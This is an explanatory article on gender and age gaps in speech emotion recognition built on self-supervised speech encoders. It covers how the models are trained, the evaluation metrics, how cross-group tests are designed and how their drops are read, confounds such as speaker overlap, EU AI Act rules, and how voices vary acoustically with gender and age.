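# Gender and age gaps in speech emotion recognition with self-supervised models

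## Speech emotion recognition and why speaker groups matter

Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the task of inferring from a recording the emotion a speaker expresses or listeners perceive. A system can use the words, how the speaker says them, or both. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023) compared speech models for this task in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*. They write that the words are the better guide to whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and the manner of speaking to how agitated or forceful someone sounds.

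Speech with emotion labels is scarce. IEMOCAP, a standard benchmark, contains about twelve hours of dialogue between ten actors (Naini, Kohler and colleagues, *Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning-Based Representations for Cross-Domain Speech Emotion Recognition*). Most developers therefore start from a self-supervised model, a speech encoder pretrained to predict hidden parts of unlabelled audio, often using tens of thousands of hours of it. Only the last step, from voice to emotion, depends on labelled recordings. These come from a fairly small number of people, so they can easily lean towards one kind of voice. When the speakers in the training data (the source group) differ in gender or age from the speakers the system is later used on (the target group), the system faces a demographic shift. A cross-group test measures the resulting loss in performance by training on one group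 only and testing on another.

### From waveform to emotion

Suppose a caller says "I have rung three times about this." At the usual rate of 16,000 samples a second, a four-second recording of the call is a list of 64,000 numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Software first rescales the list to a mean of zero and a variance of one. This removes differences between quiet and loud microphones, along with the caller's overall loudness, but keeps the rise and fall in loudness within the sentence.

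Seven convolutional layers then slide short filters along the signal and turn it into a series of vectors, or frames. In *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), each frame covers 25 milliseconds of sound and a new one begins about every 20 milliseconds, so the four seconds become roughly 200 frames. A frame that short can capture the quality of a vowel but not a rising intonation or a sigh. The transformer adds context through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every frame's vector as a weighted mixture of all the frames in the recording. The base version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 of these layers and 768 numbers per frame, and the large version has 24 layers and 1,024 per frame.

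The emotion label belongs to the whole utterance, so the system averages the 200 vectors over time into a single vector of 768 numbers. A small network on top, the classifier head, turns that vector into a score for each emotion, such as 0.7 for anger, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for sadness. The head that Wagner and colleagues used has one hidden layer and one output layer. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate one in *Emo-bias*, a study of gender bias in SER. Their system first takes a weighted sum of all the encoder's layers, with weights learned in training, and then applies three convolutions, a pooling step that can weight some frames more than others, and two linear layers. A weighted sum makes sense because the layers carry different information. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work in which the top layers proved useful for recognising words and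 the bottom layers for verifying who was speaking.

### How the encoders learn

Pretraining uses neither transcripts nor emotion labels. In wav2vec 2.0 the training procedure hides about 49% of the frames from the transformer, in runs that average 299 milliseconds, and puts the same learned filler vector in place of each. A separate module converts the original frames into discrete units. Each unit is a pair of entries from two codebooks of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations at most. At every hidden frame, the transformer's output has to match the true unit more closely than it matches 100 decoys from other hidden frames of the same recording. If $c_t$ is the output at frame $t$, $q_t$ the true unit and $Q_t$ the set of all 101 candidates, the loss is

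$$L_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity (defined below) and $\kappa$, which Baevski and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss separates near matches. A second term rewards even use of the codebooks. Because the decoys come from the same recording, they normally come from the same speaker, so a trait that stays constant throughout the recording presumably does little to tell the true unit from the others.

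Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) replaced the matching task with ordinary classification in *HuBERT*. They described each frame of audio by 39 numbers that summarise its spectrum, sorted the frames into 100 clusters with the k-means algorithm, and trained the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame from the visible frames around it. These clusters are crude, but Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent targets matter more than correct ones. After the first round, they took the vectors from the network's sixth transformer layer, sorted them into 500 clusters and trained again on these better targets. The loss counts only the hidden frames. If it counted only the visible ones, the network would learn little more than to imitate the clustering.

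WavLM learns to predict the same kind of target as HuBERT, but from altered input. Chen and colleagues mixed noise or a second utterance into some of the training recordings, always over less than half of the length, and trained the model to predict the clusters of the original, clean speech. The encoder therefore has to separate the main speaker from the added sound, so training favors keeping information about voices as well as words. The larger HuBERT models were trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by volunteers. WavLM adds 10,000 hours from the GigaSpeech corpus and 24,000 hours of European Parliament recordings because, as Chen and colleagues point out, audiobook speech is a poor match for many real settings.

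Studies of SER often list OpenAI's Whisper beside these three encoders, although it isn't self-supervised. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it to predict the transcripts of 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and they state that they got their results without self-supervision. The usual term is weak supervision because, as *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains, nobody guarantees the accuracy of web transcripts. Whisper is grouped with the others for convenience, because its encoder also turns audio into a series of vectors, and researchers can put a classifier head on those vectors exactly as on HuBERT's. But a difference between Whisper and WavLM in an SER experiment may come from the transcripts, the amount of data or the architecture, so it gives little evidence about the effect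 of self-supervision.

Researchers can either freeze an encoder or fine-tune it. If they freeze it, its pretrained weights stay fixed and they train only the head on the emotion labels. If they fine-tune it, they train the encoder's weights too. Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer layers but froze the convolutional layers, an approach that earlier work had favoured.

Naini and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of four encoders on MSP-Podcast, a large corpus of emotional speech from podcasts, and scored them by concordance correlation, for which 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning raised WavLM's score for arousal (how calm or active a voice sounds) from 0.625 to 0.679, and its score for valence (how negative or positive it sounds) from 0.531 to 0.655. Some of the gain on valence probably comes from words. Wagner and colleagues found that fine-tuned transformers do well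 on valence because they pick up linguistic information, even without transcripts of the emotional speech.

The benefit of fine-tuning does not always carry over to other datasets. When Naini and colleagues tested the same podcast-trained WavLM systems on IEMOCAP, fine-tuning raised the arousal score from 0.622 to 0.683. On VAM, a set of recordings from a German television talk show, it raised the score only from 0.294 to 0.301. Fine-tuning fits the encoder to the people and conditions in the labelled data, so how much it helps with other people has to be tested.

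### What the labels record

The simplest labels are categories such as anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. The alternative is to rate each recording on continuous scales. Besides arousal and valence, most corpora that use scales include dominance, which runs from weak to strong. Scales can separate mild irritation from fury, which a single category cannot, but they do not distinguish well between emotions with similar ratings, such as anger and disgust.

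Listeners often disagree about which emotion they hear, and a label distribution preserves that disagreement. If three of five listeners hear anger, one hears sadness and one hears no particular emotion, the category label is "anger" and the other two votes are lost. The label distribution is 0.6 anger, 0.2 sadness, 0.2 neutral and 0 happiness. Lin and colleagues use such distributions as training targets, smoothed slightly so that no emotion has a share of exactly zero. Their system can also predict several emotions at once, because with four emotions, any emotion given more than a quarter of the total counts as a prediction.

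These labels record the emotion listeners heard, not what the speaker felt. In MSP-Podcast, at least five annotators labeled each clip. The distinction matters when comparing groups. If annotators are quicker to hear anger in a raised male voice than in an equally raised female one, the labels will reflect that bias, and a system that reproduces it perfectly will get a perfect score.

### How studies score a system

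Accuracy is the share of all recordings that a system labels correctly. Unweighted average recall (UAR) first works out, for each emotion separately, the share of its recordings that the system recognises, and then averages those shares so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. The two can rank systems in opposite order. Take 100 recordings, of which 80 are neutral, 10 angry and 10 sad:

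| System | Neutral correct | Angry correct | Sad correct | Accuracy | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "neutral" every time | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 80% | 33% |
| Recognises seven in ten of each | 56 of 80 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 70% |

When nearly all recordings in a corpus are neutral, a system that never detects an emotion can have the highest accuracy. Real corpora are usually more balanced. In the common four-emotion version of IEMOCAP, Wagner and colleagues count 1,708 neutral recordings, 1,636 happy, 1,103 angry and 1,084 sad. A system that always answered "neutral" would reach 31% accuracy and 25% unweighted average recall (UAR).

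Recall for one emotion takes no account of false alarms, and F1 does. It combines recall with precision, the share of a system's "angry" answers that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the second system in the table predicts "angry" 20 times and is correct 7 times. Its recall for anger is 70%, its precision is 35% and its F1 is about 47%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all emotions. Precision depends on how common an emotion is, so a system with the same error rates for each emotion in men and women will still have a lower F1 for anger in whichever group is angry less often.

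Scales need a different measure. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) compares predicted and true scores:

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions ($x$) and of the true scores ($y$). A CCC of 1 means exact agreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, CCC falls when the predictions are consistently too high or too low. Suppose a system rates the arousal of every recording of a woman exactly 0.2 too high, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation is still 1, but CCC drops to 0.67. A system that had learned arousal from lower-pitched voices might well make this kind of error.

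For label distributions, studies use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution $q$ lies from the true one $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and lower is better. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Researchers apply it to both label distributions and the encoder's vectors. If the listeners' distribution over anger, neutral and sadness is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the system outputs (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the KL divergence is 0.44 (with natural logarithms) and the cosine similarity is 0.64.

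### Three ways in which groups can differ

Here $x$ is the sound of a recording and $y$ is its emotion label. A system trained on one group of speakers can fail on another for different reasons, and these need different remedies.

Speech may sound different across speaker groups while the same sounds still convey the same emotions. This is called covariate shift, where $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, older and younger speakers may both express sadness through a slow tempo and falling pitch, but a system trained only on clear young voices has had no examples of those cues in a hoarse, breathy voice.

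In label shift, the mix of emotions changes, and $P(y)$ with it, but each emotion sounds the same as before. Lin and colleagues give the example of a training set in which 10% of the women's speech and 30% of the men's speech is happy. A system trained only on the women's speech would treat happiness as rare, so it would choose another label too often when a male recording was ambiguous.

The same sound may also mean a different emotion in different groups of speakers. This is concept shift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$. A pitch of 200 hertz is normal for many women speaking calmly, but it suggests excitement or alarm in a man whose voice is usually near 120 hertz. A system that has learned from men that 200 hertz means agitation will label relaxed women as agitated. More unlabelled audio of women wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the error is in the link between sound and label.

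Real groups mostly differ in more than one of these respects, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a given loss. Naini and colleagues' experiments show how large the combined effect can be, although their corpora differ mainly in language, recording and emotional content. Their fine-tuned WavLM system scored 0.679 for arousal on podcasts like those it had trained on and 0.683 on IEMOCAP's actors, so a new corpus does not always lower the score. It scored only 0.312 on President Nixon's Oval Office tapes, where the speech is distant and noisy, and 0.301 on the German talk show, where the language is different and the conversations are mostly negative.

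### Uses, errors and the EU rules

The most familiar use of speech emotion recognition is in call centres. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page describes systems that judge customers' satisfaction from tone, pitch and volume and transfer angry callers to a human agent. It also lists a smartwatch that monitors mood from voice and heart rate. Lin and colleagues mention mental health diagnostics and human-computer interaction, which would include voice assistants. Employers are also interested in using such tools in job interviews. In each case, the average score understates the harm when errors fall mainly on one group. If a system misses anger in older voices, older callers wait longer for a human agent. If it classifies women's neutral speech as hostile, a female job applicant is marked down for her voice and has no way of knowing. Lin and colleagues warn that lower accuracy for a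 group can deny its members equitable access to services.

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition according to where it is used. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, including the voice, in workplaces and education, except for medical and safety purposes. The ban extends to hiring, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, and part of the official reasoning is that such systems have limited reliability and generalise poorly, which may lead to discrimination. A call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* notes that tracking its customers' emotions falls outside the ban. Uses outside the ban count as high-risk, and since 2 August 2026 deployers have had to inform the people exposed, according to the European Commission's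 *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. As of December 2026, the main high-risk duties, including the duty to detect and correct bias, do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them to this category from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will come under those duties only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

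## How a cross-group test is built and read

Suppose a system trained only on women's speech reaches 50% unweighted average recall (UAR) on men's speech. That score is hard to interpret alone, because the men's recordings may be difficult for any system, including one trained on men, or the system may do badly with any speaker it has not heard before. Distinguishing these explanations requires a second model and a second test set.

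### Four train-test pairs

The full design has two groups, a and b. Researchers train one model on each group and test both models on both groups. P(a,b) is the score after training on a and testing on b, so the training group always comes first. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| | Tested on a | Tested on b |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a | P(a,a) = 70 | P(a,b) = 50 |
| Trained on b | P(b,a) = 45 | P(b,b) = 60 |

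P(a,a) and P(b,b) are the within-group baselines, and P(a,b) and P(b,a) are the cross-group scores. The four scores are comparable only if nothing but the group changes between them, which can be difficult to arrange.

No test speaker may appear in the training data, even in within-group tests. In a small corpus, this leaves few speakers to train on. *Emotional Voice Conversion* (2021) lists 48 men and 43 women in CREMA-D, 12 of each in RAVDESS, and only five of each in EMO-DB and IEMOCAP. If the test speaker is one of IEMOCAP's five men, a model trained on men can learn from at most four speakers, while a model trained on women could use all five, so a fair comparison leaves out one of the women.

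The training sets should also contain the same number of recordings and the same mix of emotions, because label shift affects what a model learns even when the model is scored with UAR. Researchers can discard recordings until the mixes match or correct the model's outputs. Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem's *SER Evals*, a benchmark built from 19 corpora, used logit adjustment, which corrects for how common each emotion is. It also tested only between corpora with the same set of emotions.

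Model selection needs the same care. Researchers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a validation set. If the validation speakers come from the target group, the model has been tuned to a group that is supposed to be unseen.

### Two baselines and two drops

The loss from a to b depends on which within-group baseline one starts from. The drop against the target baseline compares the cross-group score with that of a model trained on the target group:

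$$D_{\text{target}}(a \to b) = P(b,b) - P(a,b)$$

The drop against the source baseline compares it with the same model's score on its own group:

$$D_{\text{source}}(a \to b) = P(a,a) - P(a,b)$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the cross-group score:

$$D_{\text{source}}(a \to b) - D_{\text{target}}(a \to b) = P(a,a) - P(b,b)$$

The two drops therefore differ by exactly the difference between the within-group baselines. (For a measure such as KL divergence, where lower is better, each subtraction is the other way round.) With the invented scores, the choice of baseline changes which direction looks worse:

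| Direction | Drop against the target baseline | Drop against the source baseline |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | 60 − 50 = 10 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| b to a | 70 − 45 = 25 | 60 − 45 = 15 |

The score drop from training on b and testing on a is two and a half times the reverse drop when measured against the target baseline, but smaller than the reverse drop when measured against the source baseline. The average over both directions is 17.5 points with either baseline, because each within-group score is used once in each column. The direction with the larger drop depends on the baseline whenever the within-group scores are further apart than the cross-group scores. Here the within-group scores differ by 10 points and the cross-group scores by 5.

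Both formulas come from work on text. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) point out that most research reports only the source drop, and that the source and target drops can have opposite signs. In their example, a model scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on another kind, while a model trained on that other kind scores 70 on it. The source drop is 15 points because the new text is harder, but the target drop is minus 5 because the first model still does better on that text than the model trained on it.

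A company that built its system on younger callers needs the source drop to know how much worse the system will perform on older callers. To decide whether to pay for recordings of older callers, it needs the target drop, which estimates how much those recordings would improve performance on that group.

The target drop measures the effect of the demographic shift itself better than the source drop does, because it keeps the test set fixed. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, explains why with an example about photographs of wheat. If wheat grows more densely in the region where the test photographs were taken, the plants are harder to count, and a model will score lower on those photographs even if it was trained on others from the same region. With the source drop, all of that difficulty is counted as an effect of the shift.

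Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains, such as from reviews of books to reviews of appliances. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty between domains accounted for 27% to 96% of the variation in the source drop and 2% to 60% of the variation in the target drop, depending on the task. They recommend reporting both drops, and using the target drop if only one is available.

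The target baseline is hard to build because it needs as much labelled training data from the target group as the source group has. *WILDS* could not meet this requirement for any of its datasets. Where possible, it instead trained on a mixture of source and target data and tested on target data alone. A mixed baseline may be too low because the model has to fit both groups at once.

A group gap is the difference in score between two groups under one model trained on both, so it differs from both drops. With m as the mixed training set, the gap is P(m,a) − P(m,b). *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, describes such an evaluation, which compares men and women on how often a model correctly detects an emotion and how often it raises a false alarm. In the invented example, a mixed model might score 65 on both groups. There would be no group gap, although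 a model trained on b alone still loses 25 points on a. Conversely, if b's emotions are harder to hear, a model trained on a may do as well on b as any model could, and b will still have the lower score.

### New speakers alone cost accuracy

A model usually loses accuracy on speakers who weren't in its training data, even when they have the same gender and age as the speakers who were. In most acted corpora, a few actors record every emotion. When an actor's recordings are in both the training and test sets, the model can learn how that person sounds when angry or sad. It can't do this for a speaker who appears only in the test set, whose ordinary voice may be as rough and tense as another actor's angry one.

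Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this loss of accuracy by evaluating each model under two conditions. In the control condition, they split the recordings at random, so the same speakers appeared in training, validation and test. In the strict condition, they used different speakers for each of the three sets and computed normalisation statistics from the training data only. They audited seven model configurations from five published papers on three corpora (RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE), for a total of 21 model-dataset pairs. All 21 were less accurate in the strict condition, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points.

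The only self-supervised model in the audit was a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder with a small trained head. It held up better than most of the others, but its losses were still considerable (calculated here before rounding):

| Corpus | Speakers | Accuracy, shared speakers | Accuracy, unseen speakers | Loss in accuracy | Loss in UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 24 | 84.7% | 70.8% | 14.0 | 15.7 |
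| EMO-DB | 10 | 96.8% | 89.9% | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| SAVEE | 4 | 84.4% | 58.8% | 25.7 | 26.3 |

The largest loss in the audit came from a convolutional network trained from scratch, which fell from 88.1% to 25.0% on SAVEE, where guessing would get about 14%. The loss of familiar voices explains only part of that 63-point drop. The control condition follows the original papers' practice of making altered copies of recordings before splitting the data, so a pitch-shifted copy of a test recording could be in the training set. SAVEE also has only four speakers, so holding some out leaves very few to learn from. The wav2vec 2.0 results avoid the first problem because that model used no altered copies.

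Every actor in the acted corpora records every emotion, so knowing who is speaking does little to identify the emotion. The models seem to learn how each familiar speaker expresses each emotion. This is a kind of emotion recognition, though it is of little use with unfamiliar speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu therefore go too far in concluding that most published performance on these corpora comes from recognising speakers, not emotions.

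Speaker identity is a more direct shortcut in depression detection, where the label normally describes the person rather than the recording. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) compared accuracy on familiar and unseen speakers, using training sets of equal size. Accuracy was still substantially lower on unseen speakers, so a smaller training set cannot explain the drop.

Fine-tuned encoders also lose accuracy on speakers who were not in the training data. Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021), in *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition, Speaker Verification*, tested 14 fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on IEMOCAP. Their best system, a large HuBERT model, reached 79.6% accuracy when the training and test sets shared speakers and 73.0% when they did not. The loss across all 14 versions ranged from 4.8 to 9.4 percentage points.

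Baah-Mensah and Owusu measured how much performance drops when the test speakers are new to the model, not the effect of gender or age. In the audit's strict runs on RAVDESS and EMO-DB, the training speakers always included both men and women. SAVEE's speakers are all men, and the audit does not break its results down by age. A properly built within-group baseline already includes the drop from new speakers. If the baseline shares speakers between training and test, that drop becomes part of the cross-group drop instead. In the invented example, if familiar voices raised P(b,b) from 60 to 70, the target drop from a to b would double from 10 points to 20, and the extra 10 would have nothing to do with the groups.

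Published studies often use the same speakers for training and testing. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023) compares IEMOCAP results from 18 publications, nine of which reported scores from tests with overlapping speakers. It recommends ten rounds of testing, each with one speaker for the test, one for validation and eight for training.

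Even an official split can put the same speakers in the training and test sets. ESD, a corpus of English and Mandarin emotional speech, divides each speaker's recordings of each emotion into 300 for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, so every speaker is in all three sets. *Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia et al., 2023) uses that split in BiMotion, its benchmark for transfer between age groups. Its within-group score for younger Mandarin speakers therefore comes from speakers who are also in the training data, and any drop measured from that score is likely to be too large.

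Preprocessing can also give a model information about the test speakers. One of the papers that Baah-Mensah and Owusu audited reported 75.7% on RAVDESS with ordinary normalisation, and 84.3% when it rescaled each speaker's features using that speaker's own recordings, including the test recordings. Baah-Mensah and Owusu count this as a leak, but whether it is one depends on the application. Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues, in *Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, found that rescaling by speaker helped when they trained and tested on different corpora, and it needs only some speech from each person, without emotion labels. A voice assistant will have that for its regular users, but a call centre will not have it for a first-time caller. In a cross-group test, rescaling by speaker also removes some of the difference between the groups, for instance in average pitch, so drops measured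 with and without it are not comparable.

### Other differences that look like gender or age effects

#### Different corpora

When the two groups come from different corpora, they differ in everything else that separates the corpora, as well as in gender or age. Schuller and colleagues list differences in room acoustics, microphones and their positions, background noise, language and the choice of emotion labels. Even the same label can mean different things. They note that "neutral" speech in one of their corpora tended to be more aroused than in another. They left out a well-known corpus of children's speech because the age difference would have added another serious difficulty.

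BiMotion's Mandarin data have this problem. The older speakers come from CSED and the younger ones from ESD, so a model trained on one age group and tested on the other is also tested on a different corpus. The English data are better because CREMA-D and TESS include both age groups, but they are pooled with corpora that contain only one. A test within CREMA-D alone would keep the recording conditions much more alike, but it would leave only 150 training recordings of older speakers, against 5,000 of younger ones.

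#### Unequal training sets

The imbalance is even greater in BiMotion's Mandarin data, which has 200 training recordings from older speakers and 15,000 from younger ones. The English data has 1,464 and 28,200, respectively. When a Mandarin model is trained on older speakers and tested on younger ones, the target drop compares a model trained on 200 recordings with a baseline trained on 15,000, so it will look large even if age makes no difference. In the other direction, the cross-group model has 75 times as much training data as the baseline, which can hide a real loss.

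Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *EM2LDL*, ran cross-group tests for gender and age on a corpus of speech that switches between English, Mandarin and Cantonese. The corpus has 1,022 recordings of men and 2,976 of women. They trained each gender model on all the recordings of one gender, so the male-to-female model had about a third as much training data as the female-to-male model. Instead of within-group baselines, they used a split that mixes all the groups in both training and test, so neither drop can be calculated exactly from their results.

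#### Few speakers, many recordings

The number of recordings in a corpus is a poor measure of how well it represents a group. Dupuis's *Toronto emotional speech set (TESS)* describes 2,800 recordings by two actresses, aged 26 and 64. If a model trained on the younger actress fails on the older one, the reason may be age or any other difference between the two women, and more recordings of them would not show which.

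EM2LDL is much broader, with 231 speakers, but one of them supplies 864 of its 3,998 recordings. The older group has only 778 recordings, so this speaker must be in the younger group and accounts for more than a quarter of its data. Li and colleagues treated each recording as a separate observation when they tested whether the differences between encoders were significant. Recordings of the same person resemble one another, so this kind of test makes results look more certain than they are.

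Scores vary a lot between speakers. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), a model that did well overall had a UAR above 75% for fewer than 10% of speakers, and above 50% for only about 60% of them. Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested EMO-DB one speaker at a time, and the frozen wav2vec 2.0 model's UAR had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the ten speakers. With five men and five women, the standard error is about 2.9 points for each group's average and about 4 points for the difference between them. A five-point difference between the men and the women could easily come from which ten people were recorded.

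The target baseline is also preferable because it compares two models on the same test speakers, whereas the source baseline compares scores from different speakers. When the speakers are the same, one whose emotions are hard to recognize lowers both scores, so the effect on the gap partly cancels out. With either baseline, the margin of error should come from resampling whole speakers, not single recordings.

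#### Gender labels and age bands

Nearly all of this work sorts speakers into male and female. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), a study of gender fairness across corpora, codes men as 0 and women as 1, and EM2LDL uses the same two categories. The label stands in for several things, including average pitch, habits of speech and what listeners expect of men and women. It ignores variation within each group, such as men with high voices and women with low ones, and non-binary speakers are either left out or put in a category that does not fit them. If performance drops from male to female speech, something associated with the label matters, but the test does not identify what.

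Age bands are less consistent. In BiMotion, the younger group runs from 20 to 59 and the older group starts at 60. EM2LDL separates people aged 15 to 35 from everyone else, and some of its age labels are listeners' guesses. A 45-year-old is therefore in the younger group in BiMotion and the older group in EM2LDL. A band can also be much wider than the ages of the people recorded. BiMotion's younger Mandarin speakers all come from ESD, and *Emotional Voice Conversion* gives the ages of ESD's speakers as 25 to 35, so that group includes nobody over 35.

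## What gender and age change in the voice, and what self-supervised models keep

Voices differ with gender and age in pitch, resonances of the throat and mouth, speaking rate and voice quality. People also change most of these when they are angry, happy or sad, so a difference between groups can look like a difference in emotion.

### How voices differ

Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and longer folds vibrate more slowly. Cartei, Cowles and Reby (2012), in *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, put the average length of the folds at 16 millimetres in men and 10 in women. Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans*, recorded 12,901 Icelanders aged 18 to 93. When reading aloud, women in their twenties had a typical pitch of 223 hertz, and men of the same age 124. Women's pitch falls by about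 0.8 hertz a year until around the age of 60, when it reaches 197, and then levels off. Men's pitch is steady until around 60 and then rises by about 0.6 hertz a year, to roughly 137 at the age of 90. The difference between the sexes therefore shrinks from 99 hertz to about 61 over adult life. Because the study compared people of different ages, part of the trend could be a difference between generations.

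Formants are the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify. Their pattern distinguishes one vowel from another, and their average spacing depends on the length of the vocal tract. If the tract were a uniform tube of length $L$, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, the spacing would be

$$\Delta F = \frac{c}{2L}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 35,000 centimetres a second. A typical man's tract of 18 centimetres gives 972 hertz and a typical woman's of 15 centimetres gives 1,167. Cartei and colleagues measured 1,022 hertz in 17 men and 1,182 in 14 women, so the simple tube is not far off.

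Children have short vocal folds and short vocal tracts, so both their pitch and their formants are high. Pitch in boys and girls overlaps heavily until about the age of 12, according to *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children*. In *Children can control the expression of masculinity and femininity through the voice*, Cartei, Garnham and colleagues (2019) studied 72 children aged 6 to 10 and found almost the same pitch in girls (241 hertz) and boys (238 hertz). Formant spacing was wider in girls (1,461 hertz) than in boys (1,397 hertz), although their vocal tracts are about equally long before puberty. The difference probably comes from habits such as speaking with the lips spread. The men in the 2012 study also raised their pitch from 108 to 152 hertz and widened their formant spacing when asked to sound feminine, so how male or female a voice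 sounds is partly learned.

Older people speak more slowly. In *Vocal Age Disguise*, women aged 20 to 25 produced 4.2 syllables a second in their natural voices, those aged 40 to 45 produced 4.1, and those aged 60 to 65 produced 3.5. Only 18 women took part, but the review *Flexible voices* also lists slower speech among the usual changes of old age.

Voice quality is harder to summarise. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of the voice with the noise in it, so a hoarser or breathier voice has a lower ratio. In *Many Changes in Speech through Aging*, the ratio averaged 13.0 decibels in people under 70 and 11.3 in those over 85, and 11.0 in men and 13.0 in women. The evidence is weaker for jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in the timing and strength of successive vibrations. *The Perception of Operational Sex Ratios by Voice* describes both as increasing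 with age. Santos and Brasolotto, in *Abstracts of the Works Presented at the 16th Academic Conference*, measured 161 Brazilians. Jitter averaged 0.81% in men in their fifties and 1.55% in men in their seventies, but the difference was not statistically significant and women showed no such rise. *Presbylarynx Revisited*, a review of the ageing larynx, notes that findings of this kind vary with the speakers' sex, the speaking task, the recording conditions and even the software.

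### Which of these cues also carry emotion

Age changes some of the same acoustic features over decades that emotion changes from moment to moment. People usually speak higher, louder and faster when agitated, and lower and more slowly when sad. A low, slow voice might so belong to a sad young woman or a contented old one. Roughness and breathiness can also come from either emotion or age.

Formants are a better guide to who is speaking, because people can change the length of their vocal tract only a little. Emotion can still affect formants, since spreading the lips in a smile shortens the tract slightly and moves the formants towards those of a smaller person.

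Groups may differ in how much emotion changes their pitch, as well as in their baseline pitch. In the hearing children recorded for *Acoustics of Emotional Prosody Produced by Prelingually Deaf Children With Cochlear Implants*, the effect of emotion on pitch weakened with age in boys compared with girls.

### A pitch rule learned on men

A man with a typical pitch of 124 hertz might speak 50% higher, at 186 hertz, when he is agitated. A system trained only on men like him could learn to label any voice above 152 hertz as agitated. That rule would work for these men, but it would mislabel a typical young woman, whose pitch is above 152 hertz even when she is calm.

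Pitch normalisation replaces the raw pitch $f$ with its distance from the speaker's own average $\bar f$. A common unit is the semitone, one twelfth of an octave:

$$s = 12 \log_2 \frac{f}{\bar f}$$

For the typical man, 152 hertz is 3.5 semitones above average, so the rule becomes "more than 3.5 semitones above average is agitated". The invented speakers below show the effect:

| Speaker | Pitch | Rule in hertz | Distance from own average | Rule in semitones |
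|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm man | 124 Hz | calm | 0 | calm |
| Agitated man | 186 Hz | agitated | +7.0 | agitated |
| Subdued woman | 178 Hz | agitated | −3.9 | calm |
| Calm woman | 223 Hz | agitated | 0 | calm |
| Agitated woman | 335 Hz | agitated | +7.0 | agitated |

A rule learned on women makes the opposite error when applied to men. Its threshold would be 273 hertz, 3.5 semitones above 223 hertz, so it would classify the agitated man at 186 hertz as calm, whereas the male-trained rule classifies calm women as agitated. Unweighted average recall would be 50% in both cases, no better than guessing.

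Normalisation works here because the system has a measure of each speaker's ordinary pitch. If its only recording of a man is one agitated sentence at 186 hertz, that becomes his average, the difference between the two is zero, and the agitation disappears from the data. Normalising the average also does not remove any difference in pitch range. When reading sentences, the men in the 2012 study varied their pitch less, relative to their average, than the women, so a threshold of 3.5 semitones may still suit one group better than the other.

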